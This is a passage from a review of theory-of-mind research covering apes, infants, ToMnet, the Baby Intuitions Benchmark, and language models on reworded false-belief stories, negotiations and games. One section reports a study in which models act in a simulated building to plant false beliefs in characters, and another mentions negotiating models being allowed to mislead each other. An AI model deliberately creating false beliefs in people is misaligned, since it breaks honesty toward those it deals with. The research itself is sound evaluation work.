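|---|---|---|---|
| The man's belief | Look where he should search | Different | Different |
| Where he last faced the object | Look where he should search | Same | Different |
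| Where he last had a clear line to it, including through known barriers | Look where he should search | Different | Different |
| An awareness relation only | No preference | Same | Same |

Taken at face value, the apes' results contradict the last row in all three columns, and the barrier film also contradicts the rule about where the man last faced the object. The results in the table do not distinguish belief from a rule about clear lines of sight. It is also too early to conclude that apes have something macaques lack, because the macaque task used looking time, the ape tasks used anticipatory gaze or helping, and results on such measures do not agree well even among human infants.

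The results in the last two columns are also fragile. Their P values are 0.033 and 0.027. As with the Buzz Lightyear experiment, P values of this size correspond to a Bayes factor of less than 4 on most reasonable assumptions. Farrar, Boeckle and Clayton (2020), in *Replications in comparative cognition*, warn researchers who compare the minds of different species not to expect results just below the significance threshold to repeat consistently, because published effects are probably overestimates.

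The repeats within the series do not remove this worry. The same core group of researchers ran the gaze experiments, and most of the apes in the barrier study had already seen the 2016 films. Twenty of the apes in the first helping study had also taken part in the 2016 experiments. Retesting the same animals can show that a result is stable in them, but it is weaker evidence about apes in general. The 2025 bonobo pointing experiment added a new task, but its human partner was ignorant rather than mistaken, so it cannot help decide between beliefs and awareness relations. A useful repeat would test new apes at other facilities, specify the looking measure in advance, and collect usable data from many more apes than the barrier study's 30.

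## Artificial observers scored by their predictions and their surprise

Researchers who study apes and infants have to infer a prediction from a glance or a long look. An artificial neural network that predicts an agent's next move gives a probability for every possible move, so researchers can read its predictions directly. Its builders can also know exactly what data it was trained on. Researchers have used both advantages to run versions of the false-belief and looking-time experiments on networks that observe agents and do not use language.

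### Objects that swap places out of sight

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes ToMnet, an observer network built at the AI company DeepMind. ToMnet watches agents, which are small neural networks, move around an 11-by-11 grid with walls, a star and four coloured objects. Each agent gets a reward for reaching the star and another for then reaching its favourite object. Touching any of the four objects ends the game. In the main experiment, an agent can see only the 5-by-5 block of squares around it, but it remembers what it has seen.

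To create false beliefs, the researchers gave the four objects a 10% chance of swapping places when the agent reached the star. The agent changes its plans if it can see the swap. Otherwise, it keeps heading for where it last saw its favourite object, like Sally going back to her basket.

ToMnet's input includes the whole grid, even swaps that the agent misses. It does not include how far the agent can see or which object the agent prefers, so the network must infer these from the agent's behaviour. One part of the network summarizes the agent's moves in four earlier games, and another summarizes the current game so far. A third part combines the two summaries with the present state of the grid to predict the agent's next move, the object it will take and the squares it will visit. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on 40 agents and tested it on 40 others.

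"Machine Theory of Mind" adapted the Sally and Anne test by making each agent pass its favourite object on the way to a star, so that it would normally turn back afterwards, and by varying the length of the path. When a swap moved the object within two squares of the agent, the agent became much less likely to turn back. When the swap happened further away, the agent's next move did not change. ToMnet's predictions followed the same pattern, although it had seen every swap. An observer that predicted from the object's real location would have expected the agent to change course in both cases.

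ToMnet's predictions were less clear-cut than the agent's behaviour. It predicted that swaps outside the agent's view would have some effect on the agent's next move, when they had none. In another experiment, the agents' fields of view differed, and ToMnet had to infer each agent's range from that agent's earlier games. It correctly predicted that agents with a wider view would respond to more distant swaps.

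### A rule about distance

A behaviour rule would produce much the same predictions: an agent heads for the last known place of its favourite object unless something changes within two squares of the agent. This rule depends on distance, not on seeing, and ToMnet had ample opportunity to learn it from about 32 million training examples of agents, with swaps in a tenth of the games in which an agent reached the star. A short paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) makes this criticism of a related network, ToMnet-N, attributing its success mainly to patterns in the training data, about 10% of which consisted of false-belief scenarios.

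Rabinowitz and colleagues had run a control that answers part of this criticism. They trained ToMnet on games without swaps and then tested it on games with them. Its predictions showed the same pattern as before, so it cannot have simply memorized how agents behave after a swap.

But a network trained only on games without swaps could still learn to give distant objects little weight when predicting an agent's next move. In these games, an agent with a small field of view often walks past its favourite object when it is three squares away, but turns towards it when it is two squares away. The network would then predict that a distant swap makes little difference. ToMnet's blurred boundary fits this explanation, since a learned weighting would probably fade with distance, whereas the agent's view stops abruptly after two squares. However, a network that represented the agent's view imperfectly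 would also have a blurred boundary.

The results cannot show whether ToMnet tracked what an agent could see or only how far the agent was from the swap, because each agent's field of view was a fixed square that walls did not block. A better test would include hedges that block an agent's view of nearby squares. ToMnet could learn from a few earlier games that agents fail to notice objects behind hedges, and then predict what an agent will do when a swap happens behind a hedge one square away. A network that used only distance would predict a change of course. The goggles test would not work here, because ToMnet always receives the whole grid as input and so has never had a blocked view of its own from which to infer what another agent can see.

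It is unclear whether ToMnet represents a mental state in the modest sense used here. It does use its summary of the current game to predict the agent's next move. When Rabinowitz and colleagues replaced that summary with one from a different agent's game in a related experiment, the probability that ToMnet gave to the agent's actual next move fell from about 48% to 30% (geometric averages, calculated from the published losses). But the summary covers everything that has happened in the game, including where the agent has been, so this does not show that ToMnet uses information about what the agent has seen. The experiment with different fields of view is better evidence, because ToMnet had to keep track of something specific to each agent that determines what that agent notices. That is close to representing what the agent can see, though ToMnet could instead have learned a separate distance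 rule for each type of agent.

The researchers also trained a version of ToMnet to report where an agent believes each object is. It learned to attribute more false beliefs to agents with a narrower field of view. But its training used the agents' own reports of their beliefs as the correct answers. This shows that these beliefs can be inferred from behaviour, but not that a network would represent them without being taught to.

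### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) adapts the violation-of-expectation method for machines by measuring prediction error instead of looking time. It tests whether an observer understands goals and preferences. It does not test beliefs, which the researchers left for later work, but any test of beliefs that measures surprise this way would face the same problems of interpretation.

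The videos show simple shapes moving around a grid, seen from above. In the preference task, an agent goes to the same one of two objects in eight familiarization trials, and the object is always in roughly the same place. The objects then swap places. In the expected outcome, the agent takes a new route to its usual object, while in the unexpected outcome it takes its usual route to the other object. The unexpected outcome looks more like the earlier trials, so an observer that responds only to visual novelty should get the answer wrong. The watermelon experiment did not control for novelty in this way, because on Heyes's account the reach that conflicted with the actor's belief was always the newer one.

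Gandhi and colleagues trained three networks, with designs based on ToMnet, on up to 28,000 background episodes that contained only expected outcomes. Two predicted the agent's next action, and the third predicted the next frame of the video. The researchers measured a network's surprise as its largest prediction error in a test trial. A network's score is the percentage of video pairs in which its surprise was greater for the unexpected outcome, so guessing gives 50%.

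| What the network has to recognize | Action network, frames taken separately | Action network, frames in sequence | Video network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent prefers an object, not a place | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 |
| A new agent may have other preferences | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 |
| An efficient agent will go on taking short paths | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.9 |
| An inefficient agent may not take short paths | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 |
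| The agent needs no key when there is no barrier | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| The agent needs no key when the barrier is not in its way | 55.2 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| The agent needs the key only when the barrier blocks the object | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 |

(The third row comes from a version of the task in which the inefficient path took the same time as the efficient one.)

The pattern of errors is more informative than the averages. The first network scored far below chance on preference because it had learned that agents return to the same place. The other two tended to predict that an agent would go to the closer object, regardless of its earlier choices. All three were nearly perfect at recognizing that an efficient agent takes short paths, but for the two that processed frames in sequence, their surprise was almost as high when an inefficient agent took a long path as when an efficient one did.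 The video network's average of about 80% over the three key tasks is weak evidence that it understood tools, because a network that always predicts that the agent will go straight to the object does well on the first two, and the video network did much worse on the third.

The researchers used the largest error because other measures, such as the average error, gave lower scores. Choosing a measure this way tends to inflate a network's scores, so the poor scores on preference are more convincing than the high scores elsewhere.

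### Surprise without a belief

*Surprise* here measures how improbable an outcome was according to the observer's predictions. It is usually defined as the negative logarithm of the outcome's predicted probability, which Rabinowitz and colleagues also used to train ToMnet to predict actions. An outcome the observer gave a 90% probability has a surprise of −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11, and one it gave a 10% probability has a surprise of about 2.30.

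A network that predicts video has to predict both what the agent will do and how the scene will look. Suppose Sally comes back and reaches into either the basket or the box. A reach into the basket looks much like the training videos, so if she reaches there, the network gives the scene's exact appearance a 90% probability. If she reaches into the box, the lid casts an unusual shadow, and the network gives that appearance only 10%. The probability of each outcome is the probability of the reach times the probability of its appearance given that reach, so the network's total surprise is its surprise at the reach plus its surprise at the appearance.

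A network that cannot predict where Sally will reach gives each option a probability of 50%, which adds 0.69 to its surprise. Its total surprise is about 0.80 if she reaches for the basket and 3.00 if she reaches for the box. If Sally has missed the move, the network passes the false-belief test because a shadow makes the total higher for the box.

The next table compares this network with one that gives a 70% probability to the reach that fits Sally's belief.

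| Observer | What Sally saw | Surprise at basket | Surprise at box |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expectation about Sally | Missed the move to the box | 0.80 | 3.00 |
| No expectation about Sally | Saw the move to the box | 0.80 | 3.00 |
| Predicts from her belief | Missed the move to the box | 0.46 | 3.51 |
| Predicts from her belief | Saw the move to the box | 1.31 | 2.66 |

When Sally knows that the chocolate is in the box, even the network that predicts from her belief is more surprised by a reach to the box than by a reach to the other location, so it fails the true-belief trial. Comparing the same reach in the two conditions solves this problem. The shadow contributes 2.30 both times and cancels out, leaving a difference of 0.85 for the network that predicts from belief and zero for the other. This only works if the shadow is equally unusual in both conditions. It also doesn't exclude the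 rule about where people last faced an object, which could produce the same difference.

### Eleven-month-olds and three networks

The 2021 benchmark assumed that infants would succeed at its tasks, based on earlier experiments with hands, puppets and live actors. In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (2023), Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues tested this by showing six of the tasks to 11-month-olds over Zoom and measuring how long they looked. Their main experiment, which was preregistered, included 58 infants, with 47 to 49 usable sessions per task. The researchers then showed the same videos to the three types of network.

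| Task | Infants' looking | Networks' surprise |
|---|---|---|
| The agent goes to a new object | Longer (P = 0.049) | One had expected the old place, two had no clear expectation |
| The agent that goes to a new object is the original one, not a newcomer | No significant difference (P = 0.071) | No difference |
| The agent goes to a new object although its usual one is accessible | No difference (P = 0.891) | Higher in the video network |
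| An efficient agent takes a long path | Longer (P = 0.008) | Higher |
| An inefficient agent takes a long path | No significant difference (P = 0.119) | Little sign of an expectation of efficiency |
| The agent fetches a key it does not need | No difference (P = 0.853) | Higher, but not in every version |

The infants succeeded clearly on only two of the six tasks. Both successes also appeared in a smaller first experiment, but the result on the preference task is weak on its own, since a P value of 0.049 corresponds to a Bayes factor of at most about 2.5. Stojnić and colleagues suggest several reasons for the failures, such as unfamiliar tools and changes in the layout of the grid. A machine that did well on the other four tasks would not be behaving like the infants who saw these videos.

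The researchers also conclude that infants expect even a previously inefficient agent to become efficient in a new setting, but the evidence for this is poor. Infants did not look significantly longer at either outcome for the inefficient agent, and the conclusion depends on finding no significant difference between that task and the one with an efficient agent.

To compare infants and networks overall, Stojnić and colleagues standardized the infants' looking times and the networks' surprise, then calculated the typical gap between the infants' average response to the unexpected outcome and each network's. The gap was 0.30 for the video network, and 0.32 and 0.49 for the two action networks. A hypothetical observer with no expectations in any task had a gap of 0.14, so it resembled the infants more closely than any network did.

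This comparison measures how closely the networks' responses resembled the infants', not how well the networks understood the agents. The infants' average responses were small, so any observer with strong expectations would differ from them, even one that was right about every agent. For example, the networks lost points for expecting efficiency more strongly than the infants did. The networks' failure on the preference task is better evidence that they lacked something the infants had.

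### Newer networks and impossible events

These networks were small, and their scores don't show what current systems can do. In 2022, Hein and Diepold reported in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants* that a video transformer, a newer type of network, matched the infants more closely, though their analysis of its errors still found problems.

Other researchers wrote the idea of a goal into their models. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) did this for the benchmark. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) describes a short program that reproduces another infant result. Infants had watched an agent jump a low wall but refuse a medium one to reach one target, and jump a medium wall but refuse a high one to reach another. They expected the agent to choose the second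 target, and the program makes the same prediction. The researchers built preferences into the program, so no experiment is needed to tell whether it represents them. Like the simulated jay, the program shows that a mechanism could produce the behaviour, but not that infants use that mechanism.

Recent work on large video models has mainly measured their surprise at impossible physical events. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tested V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, with a design much like the Sally table above. A ball falls towards either a solid platform or a gap, and then either stops or keeps falling. The ball should stop at the platform and fall through the gap, so the other two outcomes are impossible. In both settings, the model's prediction error was higher on average when the ball stopped. A researcher who had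 tested only the gap would therefore have concluded that the model understands support, while one who had tested only the platform would have concluded that it does not.

A model's overall prediction error can also be higher for an impossible video without being higher where the impossible event happens. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, compared error over the whole picture with error at the location of the event, using a model trained on videos from cameras worn on young children's heads. An early version of the model, which did no better than chance, had higher error over the whole picture for the impossible video in 66 of 150 pairs, but in 19 of those 66 its error was not higher at the location of the event. The two measures agreed much more often by the end of training. The same check would be useful in a video test of false belief, where a network's error should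 rise at the agent's reaching hand and not in an unrelated part of the scene.

### What makes a comparison fair

Testing machines avoids many of the practical problems that make infant research hard to interpret. Researchers do not have to exclude half the sample because of boredom or sleep. They can show different outcomes to identical copies of a network, so that seeing one outcome does not affect the response to another. They can also repeat a trial with one object moved by one square, or retrain the network without a particular kind of event, as Rabinowitz and colleagues did with the swaps.

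Identical copies of a network do not count as separate subjects. Ten thousand trials with one trained network measure that network precisely, but they show little about whether another would learn the same thing. Stojnić and colleagues therefore trained each type of network five times from different random starting points, though this still covers less variation than testing 48 infants from different families.

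It is harder to know whether a test measures the same ability in a new kind of subject. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) gives the example of a written intelligence test that works well for people. A dog would score zero on it, regardless of its intelligence, because dogs cannot read. Some tests for animals depend just as heavily on the subject's natural behaviour. Newly hatched chicks imprint, meaning that they follow the first conspicuous moving object they see, so researchers can test what a chick recognizes by letting it approach one of two objects. A network has no urge to follow anything, so it would fail this test however well it could tell the objects apart.

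Looking time also depends on natural behaviour, since it works only if infants look longer at what surprises them. Prediction error does not require curiosity, but it measures something different. An infant decides how long to look, and might ignore a surprising detail or keep watching a familiar one. Researchers calculate a network's error from its output, and in a video network every wrongly predicted pixel adds to it.

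Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) warn in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* against both underestimating and overestimating a subject's abilities. Early experiments suggested that dogs could not keep track of a hidden reward after someone moved it inside a container. Later work showed that the container had distracted them, and that dogs do understand that hidden objects continue to exist. People overestimated Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his owner's unconscious cues.

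Both mistakes are possible with the Baby Intuitions Benchmark. The networks' preference for short paths looks like an understanding of rational action until an inefficient agent appears. Their failure to recognize preferences may have come from a problem with the test, like the dogs' container. Gandhi and colleagues point out that the two networks that processed frames in sequence had learned a similar task in training, when the objects were close to the agent, and may have struggled with the longer trials in the test. Repeating the test with the objects close together would show whether these networks had failed to learn about preferences or had learned about them but couldn't apply that learning to longer trials.

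It is also unclear how much experience the infants and the networks should each have before they are compared. The infants saw eight familiarization trials per task, while the networks first saw thousands of background episodes. But an 11-month-old has spent most of a year watching people, and the networks began with almost no experience, so showing both the same number of videos would not make the comparison equal.

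The arguments from shared ancestry and later development do not apply to a network, so any reason to prefer one explanation to another has to come from its training and internal workings. For ToMnet, the training data favour the simpler explanation. Distance predicted what an agent would notice just as well as sight did, so distinguishing the two would not have improved the network's predictions.

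## Language models and reworded false-belief stories

Researchers can give a large language model, such as the GPT models behind ChatGPT, the Sally and Anne story and ask where Sally thinks the chocolate is, which they cannot ask an ape or an 11-month-old. The model will answer correctly and explain why. Researchers still need indirect evidence, as they do when they measure looking time, because the answer could come from patterns in the model's training text. A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous quantity of text, which includes many stories about deceived people and four decades of articles about false-belief tests. A model that only reproduced what people usually write after such a story would give the same answer as one that kept track of Sally's belief. The answer is therefore behaviour that needs explaining, like an ape's glance at a haystack, and cannot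 be taken as a report of what the model represents.

*Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) compared GPT-3 with people who completed the same sentences. Both were more likely to place an object at its original location if the character had not seen it move. The effect was stronger in people, and GPT-3's word probabilities did not fully account for the effect in people. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* explains that if patterns in text predicted people's answers completely, exposure to language might be enough to produce theory of mind. Any remainder suggests that people also rely on something else, such as non-verbal experience. The comparison does not show what the model has learned, though, because tracking beliefs may be one of the best ways to predict how a story continues.

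### A bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate"

In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski claimed that language models could match nine-year-olds on false-belief tasks. In one of his stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn with the word "chocolate" on its label. She has never seen the bag before and cannot see into it, but she reads the label. When GPT-3.5 completed a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag, it gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. In the version of the study that Kosinski published in 2024, GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds, according to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025).

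Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made the bag in the story transparent. Sam can now see the popcorn, so the label should not mislead her. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% and "popcorn" 0%. It did better on a sentence about what Sam is delighted to have found and loves eating, giving "popcorn" 58% and "chocolate" 36%. Ullman had at first reported a wrong answer here too, but he traced it to an extra space in his prompt. The space made "chocolate" the more probable answer, although it gives an observer that represents Sam's belief no reason to change its answer.

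GPT-3.5 also gave "chocolate" a probability of 98% when Sam could not read, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. The model gave a 99% probability that Mark thought the cat was still in the basket. This error is especially hard to excuse, because Mark's belief is no harder to work out than John's. The model seems to have learned that characters in such stories are wrong about where things are.

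The results for the transparent-bag story are less clear-cut. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed that story step by step to find out where models went wrong. They concluded that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognize what is in it. A model could lack this common sense and still be able to reason about beliefs, much as three-year-olds may fail the Sally test for reasons unrelated to belief. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the inference is harder for models because they have never seen a transparent bag. That can't be the whole explanation, since Ullman mentioned in the story that the contents were visible.

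Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave people and models a wider range of tests. According to the summary in *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT*, people and models all scored close to the maximum on false belief, so the test could not detect a difference between them. On a test about faux pas, in which a speaker says something hurtful without realizing it, GPT-4 struggled while LLaMA2-70B did at least as well as people. Further analysis suggested that LLaMA2-70B tended to attribute ignorance to everyone, a bias that produces correct answers on this test without any understanding of what the speaker knows.

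### What newer models get right

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested several models from 2025. Most were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. All of them solved the ordinary Sally and Anne stories perfectly. All except Grok-3-mini, which scored 0.67 out of 1, also solved the versions about what one character thinks another believes.

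Ullman's stories had been public for years, so de Haan and colleagues wrote new ones on the same principles. They replaced the bag of popcorn with a see-through shoe box that contains toys but is labeled as Nike shoes. The table shows average scores over two questions, where 1 means both the answer and the reasoning were right.

| Altered story | GPT-5 | Claude | Claude without reasoning | DeepSeek R1 | Grok-3-mini |
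|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| The character cannot read the sign | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| A friend has told him what is in the box | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| He filled and labelled the box himself | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Someone tells him about the move | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| A flower moves from a clear bag to an aquarium | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
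| A flower moves from on top of a chest to on top of a suitcase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the failures of 2023 have disappeared, including the one on the story with the transparent container. Claude also did better with reasoning than without it. The test is small, with one story for each alteration, but the popcorn bag is no longer a good example of something language models cannot handle.

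The models' scores of zero on the two flower stories are weak evidence that they got something wrong. Adu puts a flower somewhere and goes to school, Lin moves it, and Adu comes back into the room. De Haan and colleagues count the new location as correct because Adu can see the flower when he walks in, and they suggest that the models failed because they can't picture the scene. But readers also learn that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away. In Ullman's version of the second story, the character looks around the room before the question, but de Haan and colleagues left this out. A person could reasonably answer that Adu will go to where he left the flower, and the researchers did not test the stories on people.

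A larger benchmark gives a better reason for doubt. De Haan and colleagues report another team's scores on a reworded set of Sally and Anne stories, in which some characters have false beliefs and others have true ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, scored 100% on the false beliefs and 36% on the true ones. A later model, o3-mini, scored 99.5% and 28.5% at its highest setting. Both models seem to have treated many stories as false-belief stories even when the character had missed nothing. Averaging the two scores hides this, and a test with only false beliefs would have made the models look nearly perfect. These scores are too old to describe current models, but they show why every set of false-belief stories needs a true-belief control.

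Language models still have trouble with longer stories. For *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, Getachew and Saparov (2025) wrote a program that generates stories about people moving between rooms. They later added models from 2026 to their tests. On questions about 100-event stories, such as where Bob thinks Charlie thinks Alice is, GPT-5.4 scored only nine percentage points higher than GPT-4, a model three years older. Twelve students averaged 96% on stories from the same program, but that average is not specific to the 100-event stories.

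Getachew and Saparov also asked where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the same room as her. This question has the same answer as the belief question but doesn't mention anyone's belief, and most models did better on it. Getachew and Saparov take the gap as a sign that reasoning about minds is harder for models than keeping track of events. But the new question also identifies the relevant event, which the model otherwise has to find among a hundred. A fairer comparison would add a question that requires an equally long search and involves no beliefs.

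### The same answers or the same computation

Hu and colleagues think that much of the disagreement arises because a researcher who claims that a model has theory of mind may mean either that it gives the same answers as people or that it reaches them by the same computation. The positive and negative findings could both be correct, because most of the positive evidence concerns answers, while most of the negative evidence comes from altered stories, which researchers use to find out whether the computation is the same.

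To explain the difference, they describe the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead looks at its reflection. If the animal touches its own forehead, researchers conclude that it recognizes itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognizing itself, but that would be no reason to doubt the test when a child passes it.

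It is hard to test whether a model performs the same computation as people, because psychologists disagree about what people do. People might use a theory of how beliefs and desires cause action, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or go more directly from visible features to a judgement. The standard used here is that the model must have an internal state that carries information about the character's belief and guides the model's predictions. A model can meet this standard without performing the same computation as people, but giving the same answers is not enough.

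Ullman argued in 2023 that a future model could pass all his altered tests and still lack theory of mind. In his view, people judge minds by what they know of the underlying process as well as by behaviour, which is why nobody feels rude for ignoring a recorded message to have a nice day. He recommended starting from a strong presumption against theory of mind in language models. *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) instead recommends borrowing the methods of animal research, by testing rival explanations such as associative learning and building a case from many kinds of evidence.

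Ullman's presumption is a prior opinion, like Morgan's canon, so its strength should depend on the task. Language models are trained on far more language than any child hears, which is a good reason to discount their success on familiar stories but a weaker reason to discount their success on tasks that few people have written about.

### Stating a belief and using it

Suppose a shopper picks up a sealed can of crisps that have gone mouldy. A model might correctly state that she doesn't know about the mould, but predict that she will complain instead of paying. *SimpleToM* (2024) tests for this inconsistency by asking separately what a character knows, what they will do and whether that behaviour is reasonable. Its stories avoid phrases such as "does not notice", which a model could match to the right answer without working out what the character can see.

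Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, gave these questions to three fairly small models. Llama-3.1-8B identified the character's mental state 99.4% of the time but predicted the right behaviour only 28.9% of the time. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored about 50%, so Llama's errors were systematic. In most stories, it predicted what the character would do if they knew what the reader knew.

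In these cases, the model could state the belief but did not use it, so the statement is poor evidence that the model represents the belief in the sense used here. Clements and Perner found roughly the opposite in young three-year-olds, who looked at the correct exit while naming the wrong one.

Saxena and colleagues compare two explanations. The model may lack some of the reasoning that links belief to behaviour, or it may have the relevant knowledge and fail to apply it. A reminder of the character's mental state raised Llama's score on behaviour to 63.2%, and a little training on solved questions raised it further to 69.7%. They take this as support for the second explanation but acknowledge that it doesn't prove the model had the knowledge all along.

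Another of their results makes the improvement less impressive. With solved examples in the prompt, Llama's accuracy at predicting behaviour rose to 66.0%, but its accuracy at judging whether the behaviour was reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. A model that had begun to take the character's ignorance into account should have improved on both. Llama may instead have learned which kind of answer the examples favoured. These results don't show how larger models would do, and the gaps varied widely in size even among these three models.

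### Changing what someone else believes

An observer that uses what it knows about beliefs should also be able to work out which events would produce a belief it wants someone to hold. Anne does this if she moves the chocolate to mislead Sally. Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, tested GPT-4o-mini in November 2024 and found that it often failed to choose actions that fitted the characters' beliefs. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, gave newer models the harder task of acting to produce beliefs in others.

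The models controlled a simulated building, such as a hotel or a hospital, where they could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms. To make Olivia wrongly believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen, for example, a model could put the machine there, send her in to see it, send her out and then move it. Some goals involved beliefs about other people's beliefs, and some of the 600 tasks combined up to three goals that all had to be true at the end.

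GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks. Forty people did the same tasks with a visual interface, after the researchers had excluded anyone who failed two simple ones. On the false-belief tasks, these people did worse than GPT-5 and about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5, although their results varied less from one setting to another. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about a sixth as high with false beliefs as with true ones, which would lower a success rate of 80% to about 40%. Slater and colleagues call the general advantage for true beliefs a good sign for AI safety. But people showed the same advantage, and creating a false belief takes more planning because the character must not see the wrong thing, so the result isn't evidence that models are reluctant to deceive.

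The researchers also turned each task into a story with questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better at answering the questions than at acting in the tasks, while GPT-5 did about equally well at both. GPT-5 therefore does not seem to have the gap between stating and applying a belief that Saxena and colleagues found in Llama, at least in this simple world.

This is the best behavioural evidence so far that a language model uses information about what others have seen. A model cannot do the task just by completing a familiar story, because it has to choose the events itself. It could still rely on the rule that people believe whatever they last saw, which the simulation is designed to make true. A model that applied this rule to each character separately would count as representing something about their mental states, much like Butterfill and Apperly's registrations. To test for more, Slater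 and colleagues could add characters who mistake one object for another or learn things by hearing them through a wall.

Games against an opponent can also test whether models use what they infer. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models and people play an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, while a computer opponent chooses whether to inspect. The opponent learned from the player's choices and took into account that the player was learning too. GPT-5 earned about as many points as people did. GPT-5 also did better than people in a form of rock-paper-scissors, where it adapted to opponents of different sophistication.

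Other results suggest that points are an uncertain measure of mind-reading. When the researchers told models to predict the opponent's move before choosing their own, every model scored higher. DeepSeek's average rose from 18.0 to 25.1, although its predictions were no better than chance, and Gemini's rose from 14.2 to 22.4, although its predictions were worse than chance. Groups that changed their choice more often also tended to score higher. Some of the improvement may have come from becoming less predictable, which helps against an opponent that learns a player's habits. Sohail and colleagues caution that people and models can make identical choices by different processes.

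### A model of the other negotiator

When two language models negotiate, their messages can suggest that each understands what the other wants. *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving each side a private table of points for five issues, such as the terms of a job offer, so the researchers knew exactly what each side wanted. Models from two families held 160 negotiations, and the researchers then asked them about their partners.

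The models reached agreement 96.2% of the time, but only 0.7% of the agreements were efficient, meaning that neither side could have done better without the other doing worse. Choosing at random among the deals both sides would accept would have produced an efficient one 1.1% of the time. In each negotiation, both sides wanted the same outcome on one issue, yet 76.6% of the agreements did not include that outcome. The models identified their partner's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. That shows some knowledge of the partner, but the messages may not have contained enough information for anyone to do much better, especially when the models were allowed to mislead each other.

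To find out where the answers came from, Li and colleagues showed the same transcript to a model that had not taken part and gave it its own table of points. The model identified the negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time when its table matched the negotiator's real priorities, and 51.6% of the time when its table reversed them. The transcript was identical, so the difference of 15 percentage points must come from the model's own table. Premack and Woodruff similarly worried that Sarah might have been choosing what she herself would do. A test in which the observer and the other agent want the same thing will overestimate how well the observer understands the agent.

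Li and colleagues also asked each model what its partner believed about the model's own top priority. The models answered correctly 72.5% of the time, although the partner's belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. Even if the models identified every correct belief, the other 21.3 percentage points must come from the 48.8% of cases in which the partner was wrong. The models therefore identified at least about 44% of the mistaken beliefs, which required them to set aside what they knew about their own priorities. The researchers conclude that the models track the conversation better than the partner's mind, but identifying the partner's mistaken beliefs is a way of tracking that mind.

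Both models had read the same transcript, so each could have answered by working out what any reader would conclude from it. This is a simpler explanation for what looks like success on an unintended false-belief task. To test whether the first model can take account of what this particular partner has read, researchers could remove a few messages from the partner's transcript and tell the first model which ones.

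### Familiar stories and recognized tests

Contamination occurs when test items, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. Suppose a model that attributes beliefs answers correctly on 90% of short stories, whether familiar or altered, while a model that has only learned the familiar story answers correctly on 90% of familiar versions but 10% of altered ones. A correct answer to a familiar version doesn't help distinguish the two models, because both are equally likely to give it. A correct answer to an altered version favours belief attribution by 9 to 1.

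Once the altered story has been online for a few years, this ratio may fall back towards 1. Ullman apologized in a footnote for making future research harder by publishing his alterations. Hu and colleagues call a related problem "training away". Companies keep updating their models with new test items, so a model can appear more sophisticated although its underlying computations have not changed. A sceptic about apes has to amend the behaviour rule openly after each experiment, whereas a model can acquire the amended rule in training before the test, and outsiders usually cannot check whether it has.

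Researchers can write new stories, as de Haan and colleagues did, or generate them. Getachew and Saparov found that GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1 both scored 100% on the classic story, but 75% and 87% respectively on random stories of the same length. They also searched a large collection of web text for five-word sequences from their stories and found none. This rules out copying, but the models may still have known the general plot. The lower scores on the random stories do not prove that the models had memorized the classic one, since the random stories may be harder.

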